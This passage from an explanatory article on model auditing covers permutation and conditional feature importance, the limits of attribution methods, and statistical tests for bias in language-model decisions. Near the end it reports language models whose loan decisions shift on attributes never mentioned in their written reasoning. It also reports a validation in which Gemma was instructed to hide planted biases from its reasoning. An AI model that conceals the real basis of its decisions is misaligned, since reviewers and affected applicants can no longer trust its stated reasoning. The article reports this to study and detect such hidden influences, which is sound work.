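That result is wrong as evidence about the outcome (question A), but correct for question B, because the forest does respond to x2. The size of the effect may mislead, since most of it comes from cases that the model will rarely see. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also call unrestricted shuffling flawed, and propose a conditional version of model reliance. Their co-author Cynthia Rudin, with Fisher and Dominici, had introduced the scrambling ratio for measuring reliance.

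Conditional methods have their own problem, illustrated by the lender's model that scores applicants only on neighbourhood wealth. Both inputs are measured in standard deviations, and the score equals neighbourhood wealth (x2). The table gives the mean squared change in the score. For the last row, the auditor picks two random values of an input and compares the average scores of real applicants with each value.

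| What the auditor does | Income | Neighbourhood wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles one input, holds the other fixed | 0 | 2 |
| Redraws one input to suit the other, which stays fixed | 0 | 0.195 |
| Changes one input and lets the other follow it | 1.805 | 2 |

Income gets a large value in the last row, although f never uses it, because people with higher incomes live in richer neighbourhoods. Observational Shapley values gave income credit for the same reason. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the right way to drop an input is to average over its overall distribution, not its distribution given the other inputs. They point out that the SHAP software already does this, but only as an approximation to the conditional version, which encouraged other researchers to try to improve it in a way that Janzing and colleagues consider flawed.

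The method in the middle row never assigns importance to an input that f doesn't read, because the inputs f does read stay fixed. But it can make an important input look unimportant. This model uses only neighbourhood wealth, yet that input's value falls from 2 to 0.195. The value would be 0.008 at a correlation of 0.998, and 0 for exact copies.

To test whether f depends on neighbourhood wealth at all, the auditor can often avoid the dispute by swapping neighbourhood wealth only between applicants with similar incomes. If a score changes, f depends on neighbourhood wealth, and no one can object that the applicant was unrealistic. If no score changes, the auditor can try less realistic swaps and report the two results separately.

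Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing or shuffling an input and training a new model. This avoids unrealistic cases but doesn't answer question B, because the new model can use a correlated input instead. Removing neighbourhood wealth from the records and retraining would produce a model that uses income and is about as accurate as the old one. The auditor would learn that the lender doesn't need neighbourhood wealth, but not whether the deployed model uses it.

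### Limits on attribution methods

Methods such as Shapley values also run f on changed inputs, then condense the results into one number per input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this step can lose the information an auditor wants. Their result covers methods that are complete (the numbers add up to the difference between the score and a baseline score) and linear (an input's number for the sum of two models is the sum of its numbers for each model). For moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

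*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers complete attribution methods that also give 0 to any input that never affects the output. If the model's output depends only on neighbourhood wealth, every such method gives income 0 and gives neighbourhood wealth the applicant's score minus the baseline score. If the applicant scores 1 and the baseline scores 0, neighbourhood wealth gets a value of 1 whether moving to a slightly richer district would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. An auditor can find out which by entering the richer district and checking the new score.

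In this example, the attributions do at least show correctly which input f reads. But a value of 0 isn't always reliable, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They constructed functions that clearly depend on an input whose interventional Shapley value is 0 at every point in the data. The same thing can happen in a loan model whose inputs are only "low" or "high". Suppose the two always agree in the lender's records, half of the applicants are low on both, and the model gives these scores:

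| | Poor neighbourhood | Rich neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 | 2 |
| High income | 1 | 1 |

A higher income raises the score by 1 in a poor neighbourhood and lowers it by 1 in a rich one. The two effects cancel for every past applicant, so income's Shapley value is exactly 0. Changing anyone's income in a direct test reveals that the score depends on it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that if an input's Shapley value is 0 for every combination of the values that each input can take on its own, f doesn't depend on that input anywhere among them. In the example, income has a Shapley value of 0.5 for an applicant with a low income in a rich neighbourhood. The paper therefore recommends shuffling every column of the data before computing Shapley values, which deliberately creates the cases that Hooker and Mentch want to avoid.

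Other researchers respond to the impossibility result by dropping some of its assumptions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive and keep only linearity. One version of their method summarizes direct changes by averaging the output at a given value of the input, with the other inputs drawn evenly from their ranges. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear, because its scores only rank a model's parts against each other. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, but it may still be inaccurate.

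*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are correlated and several models are about equally good, no ranking of the inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across them and complete at once. If one lender's model relies more on income and another's relies more on neighbourhood wealth, a single ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two inputs unordered. This limit affects question C, which concerns all the models the same data could have produced. It doesn't prevent an auditor from ranking the inputs of one fixed f.

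Bilodeau and colleagues also report that once an auditor has defined exactly what they want to know about a model, simply running it many times can work better than many more complex attribution methods.

### When the outputs are random

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A single changed output therefore doesn't prove that changing the input had an effect. If a model approves an application in 70% of runs, two runs on the identical prompt will disagree 42% of the time. The auditor needs to compare the distribution of outputs before and after the change. If the developer reveals the model's probabilities for "approve" and "reject", the auditor can compare them directly, because the same prompt always produces the same probabilities. Otherwise the auditor has to run each prompt many times. With 70 approvals in 100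 runs of one prompt and 55 in 100 runs of the other, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 28.

Free text has no approval rate to count. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, handle it as follows:

1. Draw k responses to the original prompt and k to the changed one.
2. Use a separate model to measure how similar in meaning the responses are, both for pairs from the original prompt and for pairs with one response from each prompt.
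3. Compute how far these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Divide the 2k responses at random into two new groups, recompute the difference, and repeat this B times.

If the change had no effect, the real grouping should look like any random one. The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where c is the number of random groupings with a difference at least as large as the real grouping's. The fourth step needs no further runs of the language model. A large p-value means that the test found no shift in meaning by this measure of similarity, but the distributions may still differ.

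The auditor must also decide which changes count. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information from a prompt, resamples the answer several times and measures how often the model still gives the answer that the information supports. If it usually does, the paper treats the information as having had no influence. The paper notes that this test measures dependence, not what happens inside the model, so information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway is classed as having no influence.

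### Did the model react to gender or to the wording?

Editing a prompt changes more than the attribute the auditor means to test. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence in each question, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

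The model does depend on the words the researchers changed. It is harder to say whether it depends on gender, because there are many ways to write a patient's gender and each also changes the wording. Yang and colleagues therefore compare a targeted edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the text. Matching the share matters because, on one question about patients' care, answers changed in 6% of cases when paraphrases altered 5% of the text and in 14% when they altered 60%.

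A reanalysis of an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on two models' medical advice found that only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five were tests of colourful language on the smaller model. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the models' own randomness, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effects of paraphrasing, so repeating the same prompt was not an adequate comparison.

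The method can detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But the reanalysis used only 100 patient cases, so it could have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would make the comparison too strict.

Counting changed answers also ignores the direction of the changes. Paraphrasing should push answers both ways, but if a model relies on gender, swapping it may push them consistently one way. Yang and colleagues show this with 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping the gender changed Qwen3-32B's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40%. This rarely changed the model's answer because it usually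 gave one answer a much higher probability than the other.

### Loan decisions by language models

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They looked for attributes that affected a model's decisions without appearing as justifications in its written reasoning. For each attribute, another language model wrote two versions of every application, one emphasising the attribute and one removing or reversing it. The table gives some of the loan results.

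| Attribute | Model | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 points |
| Proficiency in English | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 points |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 points |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.7 points |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.8 points |

They used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs in which the decision differed and checks whether one direction was more common. For minority religion, the reported p-value over 2,500 applications implies that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. That is 14% of the applications, similar to the rate that Yang and colleagues got from paraphrasing, so many of the changes may be due to wording. The evidence for an effect of religion is the imbalance between the two directions, though something else that consistently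 differs between the two versions could also cause it. A quality check had already removed 42% of the proposed attributes, mostly to avoid this problem.

Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds. That seems doubtful, because stopping early when the evidence is strong and reporting only significant results both tend to inflate the reported effects.

They also tested the method on known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain attributes. In half of the cases, they told it not to mention those attributes in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right in all 34.

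### Using averaging to choose what to test

Direct tests require many queries when a model has many inputs. Bayesian model averaging could rank the inputs from a small number of queries, so that the auditor tests the highest-ranked ones first. The auditor would then use the inclusion probabilities only to order the tests.

Suppose a model has 500 inputs and uses only a few of them. Testing each input on five applicants takes 2,505 queries, including the five original scores. The auditor could proceed like this instead:

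1. Run the model on 100 applicants whose inputs are drawn independently, and compute inclusion probabilities from the scores.
2. Test the 20 inputs with the highest probabilities on five applicants each, which takes 105 queries.
3. Pick 60 of the other 480 inputs at random and test each one once.

This takes 265 queries. A poor prior or a surrogate of the wrong shape can't produce a false claim that f uses an input, because the auditor makes that claim only after seeing a score change. Either can still cause the screen to miss inputs, which the third step is meant to limit. If none of the 60 tests changes a score, the 95% upper limit on how many of the 480 inputs would have changed a score in such a test is about 21. That limit is loose, so the auditor should use more queries in the third step if missing an input would be serious. A linear screen is especially likely to miss inputs that matter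 only in combination, so the auditor should add suspected combinations to the second step.

If the model's outputs are random, the auditor needs new samples for the second step, since the top 20 may rank highly partly by chance. Screening also reduces the correction for multiple tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% requires a p-value below 0.0001 for each of 500 tests, but only below 0.0025 for each of 20. For an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, the looser threshold reduces the samples needed per test by about a third.

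Arcuschin and colleagues used a similar procedure without averaging. A language model read 30 applications per task and proposed attributes that might matter, without seeing the tested model's decisions. The researchers then tested the attributes in stages, doubling the number of applications each time. They stopped early when the evidence was strong or an attribute had little chance of reaching significance, which saved about a third of the cost. Inclusion probabilities could replace the language model's guesses when the inputs form a fixed list, but they can't suggest an attribute that isn't on it, such as the tone of an application. For a loan model with two inputs, the auditor can test both without screening them first.
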